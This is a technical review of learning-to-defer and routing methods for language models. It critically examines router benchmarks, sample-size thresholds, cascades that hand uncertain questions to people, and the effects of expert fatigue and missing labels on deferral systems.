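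Most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from better decisions about when to request them. When Montreuil and colleagues added the same correction method to a simpler router, that router matched the new one on three of the four series and did worse on Delhi.

The method also requires the true outcome after every round, including rounds without a consultation, and many question-answering systems don't get this feedback. The correction is an arithmetic adjustment to a number, which has no direct equivalent for a written diagnosis.

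## Tests of four-action routers

Jiang and colleagues tested both adaptations on questions for which they had already run every action, so they could look up the loss of whichever action the router chose. They wanted to know how flexible a router can usefully be with a given amount of data. A fixed action is the same for every input. A partition router sorts the inputs into a few groups and assigns one action to each group. A per-input router, like both adaptations, can choose a different action for each input. With unlimited data, the extra flexibility wouldn't increase the loss, but a router fitted to a few hundred questions may learn patterns that appear in them only by chance.

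### Data, models and features

Three of the four benchmarks use language models. HallusionBench supplied 920 questions, excluding 31 that the base model left unanswered. A-OKVQA supplied 1,145 image questions that also require general knowledge. FOLIO supplied 203 logic problems, in which the system decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. The base model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and the expert was its 7-billion-parameter version.

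To "retrieve", the base model listed the objects, attributes and relations in the picture (or the key facts, on FOLIO) before answering. It consulted no outside documents, so the tests don't show how well a router decides when to look something up. On HallusionBench, retrieving had the highest mean loss of the four actions, 1.136.

The expert was more accurate than the base model by only 3.7 percentage points on HallusionBench and 3.4 on A-OKVQA, and it was less accurate by 1.5 points on FOLIO. On the fourth benchmark, SMS-Spam, three simple text classifiers replaced the language models. The base model was right on 99.1 percent of the 1,114 test messages and the expert on 97.6 percent. Deferring every question would therefore raise accuracy by less than 4 points at best, but a router that defers selectively could gain more, because the two models may be wrong on different questions.

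InternVL2.5-8B scored risk on the two image benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues chose it so that the judge would not grade models from its own family, and they kept its scores out of the router's features. But it was the only judge, and on HallusionBench its scores make up about two-thirds of the loss assigned to a direct answer. A stricter or more lenient judge could change which action is best.

The 41 numerical features on HallusionBench include the confidence of each of the three answers, whether those answers agree, and how much ten further sampled answers vary. Others come from the base model's answer with the picture blanked out and from prompting both models to judge whether the base model's answer is right. On FOLIO, there are only 12 features, mostly measures of confidence and agreement. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept this set small to create a case with a weak signal and little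 data.

The evaluation used nested cross-validation. Each benchmark was split into five parts, and the routers were trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating until every part had served as the test set. Any automatic choice between routers used a second cross-validation within the four training parts. The whole procedure was repeated with five random seeds.

### The losses

The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over the five seeds. The first partition router uses k-means, which groups inputs with similar features without using their losses. The second is a shallow decision tree.

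| | HallusionBench | A-OKVQA | FOLIO | SMS-Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 920 | 1,145 | 203 | 1,114 |
| Always answer directly | 1.085 | 0.414 | 0.752 | 0.0590 |
| Best fixed action | 1.000 (abstain) | 0.414 (direct) | 0.752 (direct) | 0.0590 (direct) |
| Partition router, k-means | 0.909 ± 0.003 | 0.390 ± 0.009 | 0.720 ± 0.007 | 0.0590 |
| Partition router, decision tree | 0.910 ± 0.004 | 0.374 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.042 | – |
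| Jiang and colleagues' best per-input router | 0.897 ± 0.004 | 0.381 ± 0.003 | 0.755 ± 0.009 | 0.0591 |
| Mozannar–Sontag adaptation | 0.920 ± 0.005 | 0.388 ± 0.004 | 0.748 ± 0.008 | – |
| Narasimhan adaptation | 0.899 ± 0.007 | 0.376 ± 0.002 | 0.771 ± 0.021 | – |

Both adaptations beat the best fixed action on the two larger image benchmarks. On FOLIO, the Mozannar–Sontag adaptation beat it by only 0.004, and the Narasimhan adaptation trailed it by 0.019.

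The Narasimhan adaptation did better than the Mozannar–Sontag one on the image benchmarks and worse on FOLIO. This may be due more to the type of model than to the loss, because boosted trees can fit more complicated patterns than a linear model when there is enough data, but overfit more easily when there isn't.

On HallusionBench, the k-means router with four groups answered directly in one group, which held 27.4 percent of the questions, and abstained in the other three, which held 72.6 percent. Answering saved 0.170 per question in that group, or 0.274 × 0.170 = 0.047 per question overall, close to the measured gain of 0.048.

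These gains also leave out the computation needed to run the router. Its features include the confidence of the retrieved answer and of the expert's answer, so the system has to produce all three answers before it can choose one. By the study's own figures, that takes 1 + 2 + 2.3 = 5.3 units of computation, which would add 0.265 to the loss. The loss matrix counts only the computation for the chosen action, at most 0.115, so it omits at least 0.15 on every question. That is more than any router gained over the best fixed action on any of the four benchmarks. On HallusionBench, the ten sampled answers would add about another 0.5. This omission doesn't affect the comparison between partition and per-input routers, because both use the same features. But a usable router would need features that are available before the expert runs.

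Jiang and colleagues also varied the weights in the loss across seven settings. The k-means router outperformed the per-input routers in their own pool on FOLIO in all seven settings, but on A-OKVQA in none. On HallusionBench, it led in two.

A separate test used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. One router could also use a text-recognition program's confidence in its reading of each picture. That router's loss on 5,000 questions was 0.821, compared with 0.845 for the best of the other routers. The others had no access to the recognised text, so the result measures the value of the information more than the design of the router.

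### Why SMS-Spam left almost nothing to gain

Always answering directly has a loss of 0.059 on SMS-Spam. Computing the answer accounts for 0.050 of this, and errors on about ten of the 1,114 messages account for the other 0.009. Abstaining avoids the loss from computing an answer but has a loss of 1.

Jiang and colleagues proved that no router can improve on the best fixed action by more than the share of inputs on which some other action does better, multiplied by the largest possible saving on one input. Here that share is 0.009, and the largest saving is 0.95, from replacing a wrong direct answer (1.05) with a right retrieved one (0.10), so the gain can't exceed 0.0086.

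Even a router with perfect hindsight would have gained only 0.003. That gain is consistent with another classifier getting about three of the ten messages right. On the other seven, the best choice was to abstain, which saves just 0.05 each. A router would have to find those three among more than a thousand messages without changing the decisions on the rest. The k-means routers all learned to answer every message directly, and the best per-input router was worse by 0.0002.

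### How many examples a router needs

The base model gets 47 percent of FOLIO's questions wrong, so there are many errors to fix. Jiang and colleagues argue that a per-input router fails on FOLIO because 203 questions are too few, and they derive a threshold for how many it would need.

They analyse a router with two actions. It ranks the inputs by some score, such as the base model's confidence, rejects the lowest-scoring share q, and answers the others directly. (The letters q and α have new meanings here.) Rejected inputs go to a fallback, in this case abstaining. Write L_r and L_w for the average losses of right and wrong direct answers, and L_a for the loss of abstaining. Rejecting lowers the loss if the share of wrong answers among the rejected inputs, μ, is above the break-even rate

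b = (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r)

On FOLIO, this is (1.00 − 0.05) / (1.55 − 0.05) = 0.633.

With n labelled questions, the router rejects nq of them, and the error rate observed among those differs from μ by chance. Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the difference at no more than about

√(2μ(1 − μ) · log(2/δ) / (nq))

with probability at least 1 − δ. If this is smaller than the margin μ − b, the data will show correctly whether rejecting helps. Solving for n gives the number of questions needed.

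However, the final formula does not contain μ. Jiang and colleagues put in the AUC of the score instead, which they call α. This is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. With β = α − b, the threshold is

n_min = 2α(1 − α) · log(2/δ) / (qβ²)

For FOLIO, they report α = 0.687 and β = 0.0528 and set q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The numerator is 2 × 0.687 × 0.313 × log 40 = 1.586, and the denominator is 0.3 × 0.0528² = 0.000836. The result is about 1,897 questions, or 1,898 with less rounding, which is more than nine times as many as FOLIO has. The same formula gives 23 for HallusionBench and 45 for A-OKVQA, far fewer than those benchmarks contain.

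The threshold is very sensitive to β, which is a small difference between two larger numbers. By a standard approximation, an AUC measured on 203 questions has a standard error of about 0.037. The threshold would be about 600 if the true AUC were one standard error higher, and more than 20,000 if it were one standard error lower. FOLIO, with 203 questions, falls short in either case, but the figure of 1,898 is only a rough estimate.

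The threshold is also sufficient but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, which is about 220 questions for FOLIO with the constants in their proof. Between 220 and 1,898 questions, the theory doesn't determine whether there is enough data. In their simulations, the estimate became reliable at between 43 and 69 percent of n_min, but they simulated only the error rate among rejected inputs and did not train routers.

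### Whether the threshold explains the results

The weakest step is replacing the error rate μ with the AUC, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for it. The proof assumes that μ is at least as large as α, which is impossible on A-OKVQA. The base model is wrong on 16.9 percent of the questions, so if the router rejects 30 percent, at most 16.9 / 30 = 56 percent of the rejected answers can be wrong, even with a perfect ranking. The formula uses 0.874. Because the break-even rate is 62.8 percent, abstaining on 30 percent of the questions would always increase the loss. The routers that did well on A-OKVQA must have abstained less often or used the other two actions.

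Jiang and colleagues make this argument about SMS-Spam, where the AUC is 0.991 and the break-even rate is 0.95. The formula would give a positive β there, but they disregard it because so few answers are wrong. They do not apply the same check to A-OKVQA.

On HallusionBench, the threshold of 23 is low because always answering is easy to beat. The base model gets 33 percent of its answers wrong, which is above the break-even rate of 0.253, so even abstaining on randomly chosen questions would beat it. The threshold does not cover the harder test of beating always abstaining.

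That leaves FOLIO, where the k-means router reached 0.720 and the per-input routers did no better than 0.748. Jiang and colleagues say this is because a partition router needs less data, since it only has to find the best action for each group. They also derived a sufficient sample size for partition routers but did not calculate it for FOLIO. For a group with share p of the inputs, in which the group's best action saves γ per input, the main term contains 1/(pγ²). The most useful group they found on FOLIO has pγ = 0.047. With that value, their formula gives at least 660 questions, even if the losses did not vary randomly within the group. With realistic variation, and a fifth of the questions in that group, it gives about 4,600. By this standard, 203 questions are too few for the partition router as well.

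The decision tree is also a partition router, with at most 8 or 16 groups, and its result on FOLIO supports the same conclusion. It did worse there than every other method, and 0.046 worse than always answering directly. Jiang and colleagues say that its groups were too small for such a small dataset. But on A-OKVQA the tree had the lowest loss in the table, although the theory predicted that a per-input router would do best. The paper counts this benchmark as a correct prediction because the tree was not in the set of routers fixed beforehand. The gap between the tree and the best per-input routers is within the noise, so the result is more fairly read as a tie.

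The FOLIO result also depends on how Jiang and colleagues chose the number of groups. They tried 4, 5, 6 and 8, and 0.720 is the test loss for 6, the best of the four. Choosing the router by inner cross-validation, using only the training data, gave a loss of 0.749, which reduces the gain over always answering directly from 0.033 to 0.003. They attribute the shortfall to 4 of the 25 rounds, in which the procedure picked a per-input router. But that router's loss was only 0.035 higher than the six-group router's on average, so picking it in 4 of 25 rounds should raise the loss by about 0.006. Most of the missing 0.030 probably comes from choosing the number of groups more or less at random, since the procedure picked six groups in only 6 of the 25 rounds.

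Finally, the spreads in the table are too small for judging the gaps. They come from splitting the same 203 questions in different ways, and Jiang and colleagues say they measure the algorithm's stability, not how the results would vary with other questions. The k-means router's lead over always answering directly is 4.5 of these standard deviations.

A rough calculation suggests that another 203 logic problems could easily reverse the router's gain of 0.033. Suppose the router got this gain by abstaining on a fifth of the questions. Each abstention saves 0.55 if the direct answer would have been wrong and adds 0.95 if it would have been right. Over 203 questions, the average change then has a standard error of about 0.021, so the gain is only about one and a half standard errors from zero.

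So the study gives good evidence that learned routers can beat fixed actions on HallusionBench, by around 0.1 on 920 questions, if the features are free. The evidence that partition routers are better on small datasets is weak. Partition routers remain popular because a table with one action per group is easy to inspect and change. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the first stage of a system for choosing between language models. It groups incoming queries and sends each group to its most cost-effective model.

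### Deferral in extractive question answering

Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, tested deferral without retrieval or abstention. Their task was extractive question answering, where the answer must be an exact stretch of words from a given passage. In their setting, a phone or similar device runs a small general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-1B, and can send questions to two specialist models elsewhere, ALBERT-Base and ALBERT-XXL.

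The router is a language model with 4.4 million parameters, 0.35 percent of the base model's size. Unlike the routers of Jiang and colleagues, its only inputs are the question and the passage, so it can choose a model before any other model has run. It gives each model one score for the answer's start and another for its end, and the model with the highest total answers the question. The training loss is a weighted cross-entropy in which each model's weight is the sum of the other models' losses. With three models, these weights are usually more even than cost-margin weights. Montreuil and colleagues proved that the loss is consistent.

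The table shows each model's computation per passage, in billions of operations, and the share of 3,000 test questions it answers exactly right on its own. SQuADv1, SQuADv2 and TriviaQA are standard question sets.

| | Computation | SQuADv1 | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (base model) | 374 | 49.9% | 35.0% | 41.3% |
| ALBERT-Base (expert) | 33 | 84.2% | 77.1% | 86.6% |
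| ALBERT-XXL (expert) | 928 | 89.4% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| All three, by vote | 1,334 | 84.6% | 81.1% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,680 | 67.8% | 59.5% | 48.5% |

The router had a much lower loss than random allocation at every fee, and it sent fewer questions to the expensive expert as the fee rose. Montreuil and colleagues also report at least four times the efficiency of Llama-3-8B at comparable accuracy.

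Those comparisons are easy to win because ALBERT-Base is far more accurate than the base model on all three sets and uses less than a tenth of the computation. Sending every question to ALBERT-Base would beat Llama-3-8B by 16 to 38 points with about one eightieth of the computation. Montreuil and colleagues keep Llama as the base model because the specialists can't handle general requests. That makes sense on a real phone, but the test sets contain only extractive questions, so they don't test whether the router can recognise other kinds of request.

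The fees do not match the amount of computation either. Using the base model has no fee, although it takes eleven times as much computation as ALBERT-Base. The fee for ALBERT-XXL is 1.42 times the fee for ALBERT-Base, but ALBERT-XXL takes 28 times as much computation.

A second experiment compared the new loss with three older routers, using ALBERT-Base as the base model and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee for deferring, all four systems got 84.2 percent of SQuADv1 right. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because ALBERT-Base alone scores 84.2 percent, and deferring every question should have given about 89.4.

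Montreuil and colleagues report the percentage of exact answers divided by the cost. With a fee of 0.25, this ratio was 12.16 for their router and about 3.36 for the others. A system that incurs the fee on every question gets the lower figure (84 / 25 = 3.36), so the fee seems not to have affected the older routers' choices. But the ratio also favours any system that rarely defers, because it grows without limit as deferrals approach zero. The average loss, including fees, would have been a better measure.

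### Cascades that end with a person

In a cascade, a small model tries first and passes on what it can't handle. Fanconi and van der Schaar, in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), built one with a small model, a large model and a human. A model checks whether each proposed answer is correct, and the system compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to about 100 examples, converts this comparison into an estimated probability that the answer is right and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

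The system keeps the small model's answer if the estimated probability is above one threshold and the standard deviation below another. If the probability is too low, the large model answers. In either case, a question goes to a person if the standard deviation for the answering model is too high. The thresholds are meant to minimise

risk = P(wrong answer shown) + λ_c · average computing cost + λ_a · P(handed to a person)

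Here λ_c is the price of computation and λ_a is the price of a person's time.

The last step differs from Chow's rule, which minimises this risk by handing a question over when the large model's chance of error is above λ_a. Fanconi and van der Schaar's system instead hands it over when the estimate of that chance is too imprecise. If the large model has a 30 percent chance of being right and the estimate is precise, the system shows the answer anyway. The two criteria partly overlap, since the standard deviation tends to be largest when the probability is near one half. But they differ on answers that are very probably wrong, which a person should see first.

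The tests use multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams. An earlier round, without MMLU, used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Its score was how much accuracy the cascade added per unit of extra cost, compared with always using the large model. Sending questions to the large model at random would score zero.

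| Gain in accuracy per unit of cost | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model checks its own answer | −4% ± 17 | −5% ± 12 | −14% ± 9 | −5% ± 9 |
| Large model checks the small model's answer | +118% ± 16 | +38% ± 14 | +6% ± 10 | −4% ± 9 |

When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade did no better than random deferral on any of the four sets. When the large model checked them, the cascade did much better than random deferral on the science questions but no better on the medical ones. Checking an answer takes less computation than writing a new one with step-by-step reasoning, so running the large model only as a checker can be worthwhile. The medical result matters more for the intended uses, because a hospital would want to know which hard, specialist questions to refer to a doctor.

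In *CascadeDebate*, Chang, Kwon and colleagues address the same weakness differently. When a model in the cascade is uncertain, several copies of it discuss the question before the system escalates to a larger model or a person. They argue that single models are often underconfident on ambiguous questions and escalate too many of them.

Fanconi and van der Schaar also let the system adjust its thresholds during use, by gradient descent, each time it hands a question to a person and receives the correct answer. They simulated this on 1,000 questions from each set, with a penalty of 0.1 for using a person's time. The cascade built up less total risk than either model alone with the option to ask a person on both science sets and on MedMCQA, but not clearly on MedQA. The simulated person was always right, and the system got no feedback on the answers it had shown. If it became too confident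 about some kind of question, it would stop handing those questions to a person and so get no feedback that could correct it.

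## How far the adaptations keep to the human-deferral objective

Jiang and colleagues describe their two adaptations as "not drop-in reproductions of the original human-deferral objectives". They built the adaptations to test whether other per-input routers succeed and fail on the same benchmarks as their own. The table compares the adaptations with the originals.

| | Mozannar–Sontag, original | Mozannar–Sontag, adapted | Narasimhan, original | Narasimhan, adapted |
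|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | K label scores and a deferral score | Four action scores | K label probabilities, and either the expert's chance of error or a rejector | One predicted loss per action |
| Trained parts | Classifier and deferral rule together | A linear router | Base model, then the deferral rule | One set of boosted trees per action |
| Expert in the tests | Simulated people | A larger model from the base model's family | Specialist or larger models | A larger model from the base model's family |
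| Cost | Errors (the general form allows any cost) | Errors, risk and computation | Errors and a fixed fee | Errors, risk and computation |
| Guarantee | Consistent | Consistent for the choice among four actions | Excess-loss bounds that include the base model's errors | A bound from the regression errors, not a published theorem |

### One action in place of K labels

Row replication keeps Mozannar and Sontag's general loss from 2020 and its consistency proof. But their network could answer with any of K labels, and training could change which one it chose. The adaptation has a single "answer directly" action, and the frozen base model determines that action's loss before the router's training starts.

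Freezing the base model can change whether the system defers, as well as the answer it gives. Suppose an input has three possible labels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the base model picks the one with probability 0.3, and the expert is right 40 percent of the time. A jointly trained system could learn to pick the most likely label and be right half the time, so it would not need to defer. The router can only choose between the base model's label, which is right 30 percent of the time, and the expert, so it defers.

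A frozen model also can't give up accuracy where the expert is strong to gain accuracy elsewhere, the trade-off that the two-group example illustrated. This may matter little for a large language model, since Charusaie and colleagues saw the advantage of joint training shrink as networks grew.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) treats specialisation as a weakness. Its example is fraud detection, where a model processes thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5 percent of them. If the analysts are unavailable, a specialised classifier has to decide the cases it was trained to leave to them. Analysts also often use the model's score as one piece of evidence, and a specialised classifier can't provide a useful score for those cases. Leitão and colleagues recommend training the classifier first and then fitting only the assignment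 rule, which is how Jiang and colleagues built their routers.

### A joint loss over labels and actions

A more faithful extension would keep the K labels and add three outputs, for retrieving, deferring and abstaining. With C as the largest of the K + 3 losses on an example, the general loss becomes

L = − Σ_i (C − ℓ(x,i)) · log s_i − Σ_a (C − ℓ(x,a)) · log s_a

where i runs over the labels, a runs over the three other actions, and one softmax produces all the shares. If a wrong label costs 1, the right label costs 0 and the other actions cost between 0 and 1, this reduces to

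L = − log s_y − (1 − ℓ_retrieve) · log s_retrieve − (1 − ℓ_defer) · log s_defer − (1 − ℓ_abstain) · log s_abstain

*Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) already derives consistent losses with several non-label outputs, one per expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form as the reduced loss, with each expert's cost in place of the three action losses. Abstaining can be treated in this form as an expert with a constant cost.

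If retrieving, deferring and abstaining have expected losses of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.40, their weights are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.60. The same three labels have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which brings the total to 2.8. Deferring has the lowest expected loss and gets the largest share, 0.232. The top label's share is 0.179, compared with 0.303 if deferring were the only alternative to answering. Each added action reduces the labels' shares, just as each added expert did, so this loss would probably underfit in the same way.

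Losses above 1 cause another difficulty. Dang and colleagues divide each expert's cost by its maximum but leave the cost of a wrong label at 1. Suppose an expert errs 30 percent of the time and costs 0.1 to consult, so deferring has an expected cost of 0.40. Dividing by the maximum, 1.1, reduces this to 0.364. If the classifier's chance of error is 0.38, the system now defers, although answering has the lower expected cost. Using C avoids this distortion but gives weight to wrong labels, the smoothing that Narasimhan and colleagues criticised.

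Retrieval is harder to fit into the objective because the network being trained may also answer after retrieving. The loss for retrieving would then change during training, but the consistency proof treats the losses as given. A designer could avoid this by using a separate frozen model to answer after retrieval.

Free-form answers are a bigger obstacle. The softmax needs one output per possible answer, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write about 10^94 answers of 20 tokens. Treating whole sentences as labels would also distort the comparison with the expert. Suppose a model spreads 90 percent of its probability evenly over ten correct wordings of the same diagnosis. Each wording has a probability of 0.09, so the system would defer to an expert who is right half the time, even though the model would be right 90 percent of the time. A single "answer"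 action avoids both problems because the loss matrix records only how good the answer was.

The joint loss would be feasible on a benchmark like FOLIO, which has three possible answers. A designer could train a new output layer on the base model's internal features, but would have only about 162 training questions in each round of cross-validation.

### Predicted losses in place of the published estimators

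Threshold correction estimates the base model's and the expert's chances of error, adds the fee and compares the results. Per-action regression keeps this plug-in approach but predicts each action's total loss directly. It also differs from rejector training, which fits one function to decide between two options.

Unlike threshold correction, per-action regression learns from the base model's actual losses, so it can correct for an overconfident model. Rejector training can too, but it needs a new rejector for each fee. With per-action regression, a designer can change a fixed fee by adding the difference to that action's predicted loss. Changing the weights on errors and risk requires refitting, because each regressor predicts only their weighted total. The adaptation also drops the shared first training stage, which Narasimhan and colleagues credited with part of their results.

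The bounds measure different things, so a smaller bound doesn't mean a better system. The published bound for rejector training includes the base model's excess errors over the best possible classifier. The bound for per-action regression omits this term because it compares the router with the best choice among the four given actions, and all routers have the same base model.

Narasimhan and colleagues outlined an extension to several experts that stays closer to their method. Each model in a sequence gets its own deferral function, and the system uses the first model whose function doesn't call for deferring. For four actions, the sequence could be a direct answer, retrieval, the expert and abstention, with three functions determining where it stops.

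### Models in place of people

Replacing the human expert with a larger language model is less of a departure than it seems, because Narasimhan and colleagues used models as experts throughout their main experiments, and Mozannar and Sontag simulated nearly all of their experts. Even the CIFAR10H annotator was a composite whose consecutive answers usually came from different people. It had realistic weaknesses, with 91.0 percent accuracy on cats compared with 97.8 percent on horses, but it could not get tired or learn.

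The losses use only a record of whether the expert was right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, say that most earlier methods could just as well be applied to a black-box API.

Some of the motivation for deferring to a human disappears, though. Mozannar and Sontag argued that deferral can help even with unlimited data and model capacity, because a person may have information that the model lacks. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the expert came from the same model family as the base model and received the same question and picture. It might use the input better, but it had no extra information about the case.

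### Telling people that the system deferred

A loss matrix has one entry for deferring each question, which assumes that the expert would give the same answer however the question reaches them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. About seven in ten such photographs don't, because heat or wind set off the camera.

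On the balanced data used for tuning, individual volunteers were right 96.1 percent of the time and the AI system 97.2 percent. Choosing the right answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 99.4 percent. The system deferred when its score fell between two thresholds, which Bondi and colleagues set so that it deferred 1 percent of the images.

Each participant then judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the message and the prediction. Bondi and colleagues assigned images to conditions at random and didn't tell participants that the AI had deferred on all of them.

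The messages changed people's accuracy significantly. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Answers collected from people working alone can therefore give the wrong loss for deferring, and a router trained on them may defer too often or too rarely. A designer would need to collect the expert's answers using the message that the finished system will show.

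A specialised classifier's inability to advise the expert matters less if advice doesn't help, as it didn't here. But Bondi and colleagues had balanced the 80 images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, whichever answer it gave. Its prediction carried no information, so anyone who trusted it was bound to do worse. A model that is right on 70 percent of deferred cases might be a useful adviser. Incorrect AI advice also reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Bondi and colleagues cite.

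### Missing answers and limited time

The original joint loss and the four-action loss matrix both require the expert's result on every training example. Fraud analysts who review 5 percent of purchases can't supply that. Leitão and colleagues point out that the missing results aren't a random sample either, because analysts mostly review cases where the model is unsure.

For CIFAR10H images without human answers, Mozannar and Sontag used predictions of the annotator's errors. They also tried training on those images first and then fine-tuning on the images with human answers. The second system answered 60.81 percent of the images itself, compared with 51.67 percent for the first, and its accuracy was 96.03 percent, compared with 96.29 percent. It therefore used the annotator less for almost the same accuracy. In both cases, the images with human answers were a random half of the test set.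 A model of analysts' errors trained on records from an existing deferral system would instead have to extrapolate to purchases unlike any the analysts reviewed.

Sometimes the true answer is missing as well. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Leitão and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. It affects every column of the loss matrix, because scoring any action requires the true answer. Freezing the base model removes the need for human answers when training that model, but training the router still requires them.

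*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) handles missing human answers with expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating them from the current model and refitting the model to the estimates. Each training example therefore needs answers from only some of the experts, or from none. A constraint during training also controls how work is divided among the experts and the classifier, because ordinary learning to defer tends to send everything to the best expert, who may become overworked. On synthetic and real datasets, the method matched or beat earlier ones.

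*Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also limits the use of people, by keeping the share of cases that the AI decides alone close to a target. Its system can combine the AI's prediction with an expert's instead of replacing the AI's prediction, and can learn from several error-prone annotations per example without knowing the right answer.

When experts can take only so many cases, the best expert for a case may not be the right choice. Take two invented analysts who each have time for one case:

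| Chance of error | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Analyst B | 0.06 | 0.40 |

A rule that considers each case separately sends both cases to analyst A. If A can take only one, it should be the hard case, which gives 0.16 expected errors in total, compared with 0.45 if A takes the easy one. Adding a penalty for sending cases to A can often handle such capacity limits, which Leitão and colleagues call a blind spot of learning to defer. Here, any penalty between 0.01 and 0.30 produces the right assignment. The designer has to adjust the penalty whenever staffing or the mix of cases changes.

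How much human time a system needs also depends on how well it identifies its own errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, such as checking from a patient's record whether a kidney injury followed a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent, but to meet the same 76 percent reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent.

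### Experts who change over time

People's accuracy can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. A model with 78 percent specificity would do worse than the radiologists on healthy cases in the early morning and better in the late morning. A router that treats human accuracy as constant can't adjust its decisions to this change.

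Mou and colleagues make the expert's chance of being right depend on time t. The Bayes-optimal rule then defers when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

They trained two versions with the Mozannar–Sontag loss. One has a separate deferral output for each time step. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network is also given whether the expert was right on the last deferred case, since the system observes the expert's results only when it defers.

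For their main test, they estimated how the accuracy of three CIFAR-10H annotators changed over a session, then simulated experts whose accuracy followed those estimates over 50 steps. The last row of the table shows the results of a further test that used the annotators' real answers in their original order.

| System accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loss without time | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
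| One deferral output per step | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent network | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |
| Gain from the recurrent network, real answers | 3.8 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |

The gains with real answers are close to the simulated ones. The 95 percent intervals for the gain are 1.7 to 6.0 points for annotator 454 and 0.5 to 3.3 points for annotator 1004, while the gain for annotator 54 is too small to distinguish from chance. Mou and colleagues estimated each curve from the same 200 answers that they later replayed, with four answers per step. The test therefore shows that the method can still produce gains when errors are real and depend on the image, but not that an annotator's accuracy would follow the same curve in another session.

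Feedback on the expert's results added at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from knowing the position in the session. Feedback added more when the simulated expert departed from the usual pattern. It added 0.58 points during a temporary drop of 15 percentage points in annotator 454's accuracy.

Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week on CheXpert, with a fatigue pattern taken from a study of residents. Accounting for time raised the average AU-ROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to about 0.837. They amplified the fatigue to make the methods easier to distinguish, so the gain is not an estimate of the benefit in a hospital. They have not tested the method with working clinicians.

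In these experiments, the expert's accuracy depends on the time, not on how many cases the system has deferred. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as rising with accumulated workload at first, as the person settles in, and then falling. Each deferral then affects the expert's accuracy on later cases, so choosing the best action for each input separately is no longer optimal.

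Suppose an expert errs 5 percent of the time when fresh and 25 percent after one case, while the base model errs 15 percent of the time on the first of two cases and 60 percent on the second. If each case is considered separately, both should go to the expert, for 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 expected errors. Giving the first case to the model and the second to the still-fresh expert reduces this to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. The 2026 method therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for the whole sequence, with limits on the share of cases that the AI handles.

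The experts may also change as staff join and leave. *Learning to Defer to a Population* trains a deferral rule that adapts to an unfamiliar expert using a small set of that expert's answers, without retraining the system.

Dang and colleagues let the available experts vary from case to case, and their system learns only from the result of the action it takes. If it answers and is wrong, it doesn't learn the right label or what an expert would have said. It therefore usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random. Under assumptions that include linear scores, they proved that the total excess loss over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the guaranteed bound on the average excess loss per case takes eight times as many cases.

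Mou and colleagues suggest similar exploration for their method, because a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert can't detect when that expert recovers. In a clinic, exploring would mean sending some patients to whichever decision-maker currently seems more likely to be wrong.
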